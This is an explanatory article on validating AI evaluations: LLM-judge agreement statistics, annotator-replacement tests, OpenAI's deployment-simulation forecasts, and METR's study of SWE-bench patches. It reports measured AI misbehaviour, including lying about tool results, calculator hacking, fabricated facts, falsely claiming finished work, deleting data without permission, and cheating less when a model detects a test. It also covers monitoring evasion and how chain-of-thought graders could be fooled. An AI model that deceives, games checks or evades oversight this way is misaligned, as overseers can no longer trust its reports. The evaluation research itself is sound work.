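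Judge A reports a rate of 2%, the same as the reviewers found, so its error is 1. Judge B reports 4%, so its error is 2. Judge A is perfect by this measure even though it misses three quarters of the bad conversations, because its 15 false alarms offset its 15 misses. That balance depends on the base rate. If the true rate doubled to 4% and each judge kept its error rates, A would report about 2.5% and B about 5.4%. A's error would then be 1.6 and B's 1.4, so B would score better. Evaluators who know a judge's sensitivity and specificity can correct its reported rate for such errors.

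The ratio also ignores absolute size, so mistaking 1 case in 100,000 for 2 in 100,000 counts the same as mistaking 20% for 40%. It has no finite value when one of the rates is zero, which happens often with rare behaviour. An evaluator who drops those comparisons may be dropping the worst failures, such as a harm that appeared in live use but never in testing.

Directional accuracy asks for less, namely whether the stand-in correctly predicts that a quantity will go up or down:

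directional accuracy = changes with the correct predicted direction / all changes compared

Both judges would get the direction of the doubling right, although A would report a rise of only half a percentage point when the true rise was two points. Directional accuracy ignores that difference. It also needs a baseline, because if nine of the company's last ten updates lowered the rate, someone who always predicted a fall would score 90%. When the true change is close to zero, its measured direction is mostly chance. A stricter measure, interval-aware decision agreement, accounts for the margin of error around each change.

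### How much agreement to expect

Judge B's positive agreement of 75% is hard to interpret without knowing how well a second team of reviewers would agree with the first. Suppose a second team reads the same 1,000 conversations and flags 20, of which 15 are among the first team's 20. Its positive agreement is also 75%, and its kappa is 0.74. These figures are the noise ceiling, the agreement that a comparator reaches with itself or its peers on repeated judgement. Judge B finds as many of the first team's flags as the second team does, but its kappa is only 0.49 because it raises 25 false alarms and the second team raises 5.

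A judge whose own judgements contain little noise may agree with each reviewer better than two inconsistent reviewers agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict*, the average kappa between human raters was 0.801, and four models agreed with the humans clearly more than the humans agreed among themselves. The researchers leave open whether such models are more reliable than people or oversimplify complex judgements.

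In some fields, human graders differ widely, so the ceiling on agreement is low. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' exams in German law. The highest and lowest grades for the same answer were 6.47 points apart on average, on a scale of 0 to 18. BenGER is a benchmark in which language models write such exam answers and an LLM judge marks them. To check the judge, three reviewers marked each of 45 answers without knowing whether a person or a model had written it. The highest and lowest scores for the same answer differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100.

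The study measures the reviewers' reliability with an intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers rather than from the graders. It was 0.84 for the average of three reviewers, which implies about 0.64 for a single reviewer. If the reviewers' errors are independent, even a judge whose scores matched the true quality of every answer would have a correlation of only about 0.92 (the square root of 0.84) with that average. A judge with a correlation of 0.76 is therefore closer to the best achievable result than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

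### Testing whether a judge can replace a reviewer

Evaluators who know the ceiling must still decide how far below it a judge may fall. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that gives a yes-or-no answer to whether a model can replace a human rater. The test requires at least three people to label the same random sample, typically 50 to 100 cases.

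The evaluator sets one reviewer aside and checks, case by case, whether the judge or that reviewer agrees better with the others. Suppose that on 100 conversations the judge does at least as well as the reviewer on 90, and the reviewer does at least as well as the judge on 92, with ties counting for both. The judge is 2 percentage points behind. Because a judge is much cheaper than a person, the test lets it fall short by a chosen margin, such as 15 points, and then asks whether the true shortfall is reliably smaller than that:

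t = (0.02 − 0.15) / 0.043 ≈ −3.1

The standard error of the difference is 0.043. A result this far below zero is very unlikely if the true shortfall is 15 points or more, so the judge wins against this reviewer. The evaluator repeats the comparison for each reviewer, corrects for multiple tests, and accepts the judge if it wins against at least half of them. Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, and on nine of them, at least one model passed with some form of prompt.

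The margin is a problem when the behaviour is rare. A sample of 100 refund conversations will contain about 2 bad ones, so a judge that never flags anything will be only about 2 points behind any competent reviewer. That is well inside a 15-point margin, so the judge would pass. The company would need the modified procedure that Calderon and colleagues offer for unbalanced labels.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that drops the requirement that the same people label every case, which 11 of the paper's 20 datasets didn't meet. It takes at least three human labels for each case, replaces one with the model's, and measures how agreement within the panel changes. By default, the model passes if researchers can be confident that the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10%. The agreement measure corrects for chance, so a judge that never flagged anything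 should fail if the sample contains enough bad conversations. In the main experiment, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset.

Omar and colleagues recommend their test only where chance-corrected agreement between humans is at least 0.2, because below that there is too little human agreement for a judge to preserve. A judge that passes either test can stand in for a typical reviewer, but it may make the same mistakes as the reviewers.

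### Several statistics for one judge

Nagl and colleagues' main criterion was the alternative annotator test, but they also reported other statistics and explained what each adds. The main ones are below, with results for their primary judge, GPT-5.4-mini.

| Statistic | Reason for including it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | People will use the benchmark to put systems in order | 0.76 |
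| Mean absolute error | A uniformly strict judge could still have a high correlation | 10.8 points out of 100 |
| Cohen's kappa for pass or fail | German grading turns on the pass mark | 0.60 |
| Intraclass correlation | The reviewers' own reliability limits what a judge can reach | 0.84 |
| Alternative annotator test | It addresses directly whether the judge can replace a reviewer | Won against 3 of 5 reviewers on human-written answers |

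The judge's scores differed from the reviewers' average by 10.8 points on a typical answer, but by only 0.01 points when averaged across all answers, because harsh and generous marks cancelled out. A judge like this could estimate a class's average mark quite well but still be unfair to individual students. On the German scale of 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass, the judge's typical error was 2.7 points.

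The judge did worse on answers written by language models, which are the ones the benchmark exists to mark. Its correlation with the reviewers on these answers fell to 0.64, and it beat none of the reviewers. The small sample may partly explain this, since only 15 of the 45 answers came from models, and a judge can't win without enough cases to establish that its shortfall is small. Small samples also make its success on human-written answers fragile. Each reviewer had marked between 7 and 21 answers instead of the recommended 50 to 100, and the confidence interval for the share of reviewers beaten ran from 0.15 to 0.95. The researchers call the result a promising direction.

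Their ranking of 12 systems is less sensitive to the choice of judge. Five other judges put the systems in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.97, partly because errors on single answers tend to cancel out when averaged into a system's score. These correlations measure agreement among models, not agreement with people.

### Matching the statistic to the decision

The choice of statistic often follows the form of the rating. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies and describes the usual choices as kappa or intraclass correlation for categories, Pearson or rank correlation for continuous scores, and win rates for choices between two answers. The form of the rating narrows the options, but the same flags can serve different purposes. On the company's 1,000 conversations, judge A gives the better estimate of the rate, while judge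 B is far better at finding customers who received an improper promise. The company should therefore decide what it will use the judge for before it compares scores.

| Decision | Main statistic | Report beside it | What a good score can hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting a rate | Symmetric multiplicative error | The four counts | Misses and false alarms that cancel only at this base rate |
| Telling whether an update helped | Directional accuracy | The size of each change and its margin of error | Changes with the right direction but the wrong size |
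| Ranking systems | Rank correlation between the systems' average scores | The gaps between neighbouring systems | Scores that are all too high or too low |
| Catching rare cases | Positive percent agreement, as a fraction | The share of the judge's flags that reviewers confirm | A sample with too few bad cases to support the figure |
| Passing or failing individual work | Cohen's kappa at the pass mark | Mean absolute error, and the average error with its sign | Whether the judge is too strict or too lenient |
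| Replacing a reviewer | The alternative annotator test, adjusted for rare labels | The noise ceiling | Mistakes that the reviewers share |

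## Old or public conversations in place of live traffic

The company's engineers wrote its test conversations, so the test customers ask what the engineers expect customers to ask. Real messages would make better test cases, and the company already has some from the scripted chatbot that the assistant will replace. It could cut each old conversation off after a customer's message and have the new assistant write the next reply.

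Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. They used it to forecast how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave, then compared the forecasts with what happened in live traffic.

### From old conversations to a forecast

The procedure has five steps:

1. The evaluator picks user messages at random from recent traffic with the current model. Each conversation is kept up to that message, and everything after it is dropped. The part that remains is the prefix.
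2. The unreleased model writes the next reply to each prefix, in a setting as close to the live product as possible.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. An LLM grader, with a fixed prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, labels the replies. The share it flags is the forecast, which the evaluator now freezes.
5. After release, the same graders label live conversations with the new model, and the evaluator compares the two rates.

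Random sampling lets the evaluator read the result as a rate. Conventional safety tests use prompts chosen because they are hard, so a 10% failure rate on them doesn't mean that 10% of users will see a failure. But the simulation covers only one reply, so it doesn't show what the support assistant would say if it half-promised a refund and the customer pressed for a firm answer. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, though those conversations came from general ChatGPT use rather than disputes about money.

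The study covered four releases of ChatGPT's reasoning models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful replies, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine concern honesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work that isn't done.

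The researchers compared the simulation with two baselines. The first was OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" test, which covers nine of the harmful-content categories and is built from real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. The second assumed that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. The researchers preregistered three hypotheses, filing them publicly before seeing the outcomes. They expected that the simulation would beat the first baseline, that it would beat the second, and that no new kind of misalignment would appear in more than about 3 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns.

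The researchers made only the GPT-5.4 forecast without knowing the outcome, because they simulated the earlier releases in retrospect. They registered that forecast on 6 March 2026, before the model came out, but revised it after the release, on 20 April, once they had made the simulation more realistic. They first looked at the live results the next day.

### How good the forecasts were

The nine content categories and three changes of model give 27 cases in which a rate could rise or fall. In 13 of them, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts did so in 7.

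The simulation clearly beat the challenging prompts, but they were a weak baseline. Always predicting a rise would have been right 8 times. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where the prompts produced no failures in either the old or the new model, and the researchers counted a tie as wrong. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

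The rates themselves are harder to predict. These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
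| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method at its best, since the simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. The researchers scored each forecast by how probable it made the live counts. Over all 20 categories, the simulation scored no better on average than the forecast of no change (p = 0.66, where a convincing result would be below 0.05), though it scored better in 11 of them.

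OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median symmetric multiplicative error of 1.5 across the releases. For GPT-5.4, the published rates yield a median of about 1.5 for both the simulation and the no-change forecast. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and live rates. But some of these behaviours are over a hundred times more common than others, so any forecast that puts the common ones high and the rare ones low will correlate well. On the GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is just under 0.9 for both methods.

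The researchers reply that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours a no-change forecast, and that release decisions depend on the rates that did change. Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8. The simulation may be more useful in this respect, since a no-change forecast can never warn of a change. But comparing the two only on these categories favours the simulation, because they were selected in a way that guarantees the no-change forecast is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each.

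Whoever decides on a release has only the forecast and doesn't know which rates will change. The forecast implied a change of at least 1.5 times from GPT-5.2's live rates in eight categories, and the rate moved in the predicted direction in five of them. Harassment, one of the three failures, suggests that it is better to compare simulated rates with each other. The simulation underestimated harassment for both models, giving 36.5 for GPT-5.4 and 37.6 for GPT-5.2, whose live rate was 56.0. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's live rate therefore implies a large improvement, while comparing the two simulated rates shows almost no change. The researchers compared simulated rates when they scored direction.

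The evidence against the challenging prompts is stronger for direction than for rates. The simulation's advantage on rates was not statistically significant with the original March forecasts (p = 0.13), but it was with the April revision (p = 0.006). The researchers then found a mistake in how they had calculated the estimates from the challenging prompts, and correcting it gave p = 0.047. Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they say the result should not count as confirmation.

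The audit of live GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misalignment, which supports the third hypothesis. This conclusion assumes that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in the sample. The only evidence for this assumption is one case, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1 and would have been found by the audit before that model's release.

### The 21-fold miss

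Calculator hacking, in which the model passes off browser arithmetic as a search, also had the worst forecast for GPT-5.4. The live rate was about 21 times the predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns. The forecast implied a fall of about 85% from the previous rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled.

A forecast can go wrong because the old conversations differ from the new ones or because the simulated environment differs from the live product. Williams and colleagues separated the two causes by running an extra simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own live traffic. This removed the difference in conversations, so any remaining gap between the simulated and live rates had to come from the environment or chance. They measured the effect of the old conversations by comparing this simulation with the original one, in which GPT-5.4 had answered prefixes from GPT-5.2's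 traffic.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated replies with different software from the software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since changed this. This is encouraging, because an engineering fault is easier to fix than a change in how people use the product. But errors from the environment and from unrepresentative conversations can also cancel. If a poor environment halves a rate and unrepresentative conversations double it, the forecast will be exactly right, and fixing only the environment will make the forecast double the true rate.

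The evaluator can do half of this check before release by having the current model answer prefixes from its own traffic and comparing the result with its known live rate. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 for its July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 and found a median error of 1.5 from the environment alone. Some of the errors were small enough to be due to chance, but several were not.

The company could run the same check on its scripted chatbot. Suppose a customer asked in March where a refund was, and the chatbot looked up the order and found that the refund had not been paid. If the chatbot looks up the order again in June, after the refund has gone through, its reply will be different even though neither the customer's message nor the chatbot has changed.

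Old conversations introduce their own errors, and the best period to sample isn't obvious. A long period covers more kinds of use, while a recent one is closer to how people will use the new model. Williams and colleagues used long periods but later doubted that choice, because the rate in a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next. Changes to ChatGPT's instructions during those weeks complicate the comparison, but it suggests that recent conversations would have been better.

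If a new model lets people do things they couldn't do before, even recent conversations won't include those uses. Sample size also limits which failures can be found. OpenAI says its experiments could not measure anything rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that internal use of a model built for very long tasks revealed failures that existing pre-deployment evaluations had missed.

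### Whether the model can tell

Conventional tests are easy to recognise, and Williams and colleagues wanted to know whether simulated conversations are too. They had GPT-5.2 reply in live, simulated and conventional test settings, and counted how often their detector model classified a transcript as a test. They also had two monitors read GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. One looked for statements that someone was testing GPT-5.2's alignment, and the other for "metagaming", which is any reasoning about how others will oversee or grade the work.

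| Measure | Live traffic | Simulation | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector says "test" | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model writes that its alignment is under test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

On every measure, the simulation is far closer to live traffic than most conventional tests are. But the 26.8% pools 15 sets of tests of very different sizes, and nearly all of it comes from one large set in which the model has a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. In eight of the 15 sets, the model never wrote that it was being tested.

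It is less clear how much this awareness distorts results, or in which direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied agents that come across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task, and compared their behaviour in safety tests with their behaviour in similar situations in live use. All six models did worse in the tests, although people usually worry that a model will behave better when it thinks it is being watched. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did, and the correct purpose and a false one shifted its performance in opposite directions.

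A newer model seems to react differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts an agent to cheat, stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed (57% to 53%). The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative and reports the comparison for one environment. The added line also hints at what the test measures, so it may have worked for the reason Hsu and Arnesen give. Evaluators can't correct for awareness by assuming that live behaviour will be somewhat worse than test behaviour, because the gap has gone in both directions.

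### Realistic tools and correct rates

Agents that use tools are harder to simulate than chatbots. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, and each result depends on files, networks and services that have changed since the original run. An unreleased model can't safely use the live versions.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. To make the inventions plausible, they gave the simulating model four kinds of help:

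- the original run, so that an identical command could receive an identical result, including any failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could actually run commands
- a database of past tool calls and the responses to them
- access to network services that allowed it to read but not to change anything

To test realism, a discriminator based on GPT-5.4 was given a real and a simulated continuation of the same prefix and asked which was real. Guessing would lead it to pick the simulated one 50% of the time. It did so 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no help and 49.5% when the simulator had all four kinds of help.

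This is a good result for realism, but a realistic simulation can still give inaccurate rates of behaviour. Suppose an agent deletes files without permission in 50 of every 100,000 real runs and never does so in simulation. A discriminator that recognised every such deletion as real, and guessed on all the other pairs, would be right 50.025% of the time. The simulation would look almost perfect on this test despite missing the behaviour completely. A score near 50% could also mean that the discriminator is weak.

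There is a hint of this in the experiment, where the real continuations came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 was more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories in its pre-release simulation of this coding traffic. The two sets of continuations therefore differed in misalignment, which the simulation was meant to measure, yet the discriminator did little better than chance at telling them apart.

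A more direct check is to simulate a model whose live rates are known. When GPT-5.4 answered prefixes from its own coding traffic, with simulated tools, OpenAI found that the rates of misalignment were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. This supports the forecasts more than the 49.5% figure does, although wide margins of error make such a test easier to pass.

OpenAI has kept using the method. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the main model in that series, the discriminator was Sol itself, and it chose the simulated run 42% of the time. The simulation predicted that Sol would take seriously misaligned actions in coding work, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of internal use then showed increases of similar size. This is a second success for the method, though OpenAI reported it loosely. OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra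 reports a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT, but could not compare them fairly with the live rates because it had since changed the simulation too much. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it compared two simulations and expected a drop of about 30% in false claims of completed work and no calculator hacking. The calculator hacking prediction deserves some suspicion after the 21-fold miss, though the environment has improved since then. All of these checks come from OpenAI, and an outside group could not repeat them without its live traffic.

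### One grader for the forecast and the outcome

In the ChatGPT study, the same GPT-5 graders labelled the simulated and live replies. This avoids differences caused by changing graders, but it means that the comparison tests whether the simulation predicts what the graders will flag. If the graders make the same errors on both sets of replies, the forecast will look accurate.

Suppose the company's judge never recognises "we'll see you right" as a promise of a refund. The assistant makes improper promises in 4% of conversations, and in half of those it uses that phrase. The judge flags 2% of conversations both in the simulation and after release, so the forecast appears perfect even though both figures are half the true rate.

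False alarms can also hide an error in the simulation. If a behaviour occurs once per 100,000 turns in the simulation and three times per 100,000 in live use, the forecast is wrong by a factor of 3. If the grader adds 10 false alarms per 100,000 turns to each, the reported rates are 11 and 13, and the forecast appears to be wrong by a factor of only about 1.2. The effect is stronger for rarer behaviours, because false alarms make up more of the count. OpenAI acknowledges that its grader for fabricated facts has lower precision, meaning that more of its flags are false alarms.

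A further weakness is that, in several categories, the grader relies on the model's chain of thought. For example, it counts a fabricated fact only if the chain of thought indicates that the statement is untrue. A model that learned to leave out such remarks would seem to have improved, both in the simulation and after release. Williams and colleagues say that OpenAI had validated these graders for earlier system cards, and they list this dependence on readable reasoning among the method's limits. Reusing the grader cannot reveal either problem. To detect them, people have to read some of both the simulated and live replies, including replies that the grader passed.

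### WildChat, for evaluators without live traffic

An outside auditor has no ChatGPT logs to draw prefixes from. WildChat is a public substitute. It contains a million conversations, collected between April 2023 and May 2024, from people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats released. The conversations are old, and people who know that strangers will read their chats may avoid sensitive subjects.

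Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting estimates differed from the live rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for simulations based on OpenAI's recent traffic. For a behaviour with a live rate of 20 per 100,000, that means an estimate of about 8 or about 49. This is accurate enough to distinguish common failures from rare ones, but less useful for comparing models. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

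Sheahan and Carroll ran a separate analysis with five models, adding GPT-5 and the older o3, and 19 categories. Its figures aren't comparable with the paper's. They found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate, and that the estimates and live rates had a correlation of 0.65. They call the predictions surprisingly accurate, which is reasonable given the age of the conversations, but for a live rate of 20 per 100,000, an estimate within a factor of 11 could be anywhere from about 2 to 220. They also ranked the five models within each category by WildChat rate and by live rate, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57.

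Old chats may be able to reveal new faults. Calculator hacking did not exist when people wrote the WildChat conversations, yet GPT-5.1 did it at similar rates on WildChat and in live use. A conversation prefix only needs to give the model an occasion to misbehave, and an ordinary request involving arithmetic might do that.

Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. In the five-model analysis, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment categories from 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for one category, concealed uncertainty, which makes sense because a confident answer looks much the same whether or not the model had doubts. With the paper's three models, the average error rose from 2.5 to 3.1, which could have been chance.

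WildChat is least accurate for behaviour connected with tools and longer tasks. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger in six such categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, than in the others. They must have calculated this multiple differently from their averages, because the same six make up most of the eight misalignment categories, whose average error was only 3.6. A few rates close to zero can produce enormous ratios, so the 37 is better read as a sign that something is badly wrong than as a typical error. These categories were also significantly worse on a second measure, which allows for small counts.

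This is probably because WildChat contains little of this kind of work. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The errors may be even larger for coding agents, because the live rates came from ChatGPT, where long tasks with tools are much less common than in Codex.

Newer public data could help. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and the rest from work by the research group Transluce. Severe monitoring evasion and severe overstatement of success each occurred in around 2% of the sessions. These are direct measurements of agents already in use. An auditor could use prefixes from such sessions to forecast how an unreleased agent will behave, but someone with live traffic would first have to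 check those forecasts, as OpenAI did for WildChat.

### The agreement between WildChat and Petri

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare models from four developers. They gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They then compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for alignment audits, which leads a model through long invented scenarios with opportunities to deceive, preserve itself or undermine oversight. For the 11 models that appeared in both rankings, the rank correlation was 0.973, and the two methods agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs.

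The agreement is surprising because the methods have so little in common. One uses short, everyday chats from years ago, and the other uses artificial scenarios designed to provoke rare and serious failures. Both stand in for the developers' live traffic, which is private, so for most of these models nobody outside the developer can tell whether either ranking is right.

Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement but don't know which is correct. The first is that models differ in a broad tendency to behave safely, which shows in everyday chats as well as in extreme scenarios. A cheap test on public conversations would then provide evidence about serious risks. The second, which they call more cautious, is that Petri's overall score depends largely on ordinary failures such as inventing facts, following instructions poorly or going along with requests the model should refuse.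 Both methods would then be measuring general quality, and their agreement would provide little evidence about deception or sabotage.

The correlation fits both explanations equally well. Recalculating Petri's ranking from the serious failures alone, and checking whether it still matches WildChat's, could separate them. If the correlation fell sharply, the second explanation would be the better one. Release dates could also explain the correlation, since the two methods showed similar trends over time. Two measures that mainly follow how recent a model is will rank models alike even if they detect different faults.

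The judge, GPT-5.4, graded models from its own developer, OpenAI, along with competitors' models, and Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that it may have favoured replies that follow OpenAI's policies. When they repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed places, so the ranking depends little on which of these two models is the judge. But o3 is also from OpenAI, so this comparison wouldn't reveal a preference that both judges share. Testing for one would require a judge from another developer or a panel of people.

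## Automated graders in place of the people who accept the work

The maintainers of a software project decide whether to accept a proposed change. Coding benchmarks usually replace that decision with automatic tests, much as the company with the support assistant replaces its review team with an LLM judge. Software is a good place to study this substitution because researchers can ask maintainers, many of whom are still active, to review work that the tests have already graded.

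*Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by Parker Whitfill, Cheryl Wu and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, examines code written for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. A PR, or pull request, is a code change that someone submits for review, and merging it into "main" makes it part of the project. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, an AI agent receives a description of a fault or missing feature, along with the code from before the problem was solved, and writes a patch. The patch must then pass a set of tests that the agent hasn't seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved, and the others check that the rest of the program still works.

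### What the maintainers accepted

METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and either accepted each one or requested changes. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. METR didn't tell them which patches came from AI.

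The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, although the projects had once accepted all of them. METR treats 68% as the noise ceiling and divides each model's acceptance rate by it. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, the normalised rate is 34 / 68, or 50%. The human patches all pass the tests, so the test scores need no adjustment.

Averaged across the models, acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the test score with normalisation and 34.9 points below without it. The approximate rates below follow from these two gaps. They are shares of all attempts, and patches that failed the tests count as rejected.

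| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 58% | 23% | 34.9 points |
| Normalised by the human result | 58% | 33% | 24.2 points |

METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment. The normalised gap is the fairer figure because it accounts for maintainers rejecting some human patches too. But the 68% comes from only 47 patches and has a 95% confidence interval of about 54% to 80%, which METR's error bars leave out. At the two ends of that interval, the normalised gap would be about 15 and 29 points. The tests would still overstate acceptance, but the study can't show precisely by how much.

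The gap also varied by project. It was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest each had one reviewer, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the project and how much from the reviewer.

Some of the study's conditions favoured the agents. METR deleted stray debugging files from their patches and asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, which would normally be a reason to request changes. Other conditions were unrealistic. The maintainers couldn't run the usual automatic checks on the old code, and they may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the ceiling.

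### Why they rejected patches that passed

The maintainers chose a main reason for each rejection. The mildest was poor code quality, for example a verbose patch or one that ignored the project's conventions. The more serious reasons were that the patch broke other code or didn't properly solve the problem.

Maintainers' reasons for rejecting patches that pass the tests call for different remedies. A rejection for poor style reflects a criterion outside the benchmark, since the tests don't measure style. When maintainers reject a patch because it doesn't solve the problem, the tests have missed an error they were meant to detect, which better tests could catch.

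The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without solving the problem. They accepted few more from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet. Its test score still rose, because many patches went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality as the only complaint. The next model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, improved mainly in code quality.

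An earlier, smaller study suggested the same problem. For METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged none of them ready to merge. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own. The reviewers estimated that fixing a passing patch would take 26 minutes on average, whereas the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours.

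That result isn't directly comparable with the later one, though it looks harsher. The 2025 reviewers counted missing tests as a failure, and the human solutions to their tasks averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the 2026 study. The 2026 study also used actual maintainers, who didn't know the source of each patch, and measured how often they rejected human work.

### Patches that fail the tests

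The main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every patch that fails the tests. METR checked this with 31 failing patches for 27 problems and found an acceptable patch for only one problem. The sample was small and not random.

Automated tests can reject correct patches. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of these problems. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct patch that gives the function another name fails. In another, the original human change fixed three faults and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one.

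The audit found flaws in 59.4% of the problems it covered, but these were problems that a strong model kept failing, so that figure is far too high for the benchmark as a whole. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full 500. A patch can also be functionally correct but too untidy for a maintainer to accept.

METR's main result would hold even if there were many such errors. On the averages in the table, about 42% of attempts failed the tests. To close the normalised gap, maintainers would have to accept nearly 40% of those failures, about the same share as they accepted of patches that passed. If the tests carry any information about quality, maintainers should accept a smaller share of the patches that failed than of those that passed.

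SWE-Bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, has similar faults. OpenAI recommended it after the audit, then withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests reject correct work because it lacks details the task didn't specify, while others check so little that an incomplete fix passes. These errors can offset each other in the overall score, as a judge's misses and false alarms can.

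### Trends and newer models

METR says the evidence on whether the gap is growing is weak, and five models are too few to settle the question. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than normalised acceptance, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference was not significant at the 5% level. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

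METR doesn't conclude from the size of the gap that agents are incapable of passing review, since better prompting might fix many of the complaints about style. Each agent had one attempt, while human programmers usually get feedback and revise their work, so METR doesn't claim that the comparison between them is fair. It warns against reading a score of 60% as the ability to resolve 60% of real issues, but it doesn't say that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

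The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations of models have since surpassed. As of 16 November 2026, METR's *Notes*, its list of shorter research updates, included no follow-up. Other groups have instead tried to build the maintainers' standards into the grader.

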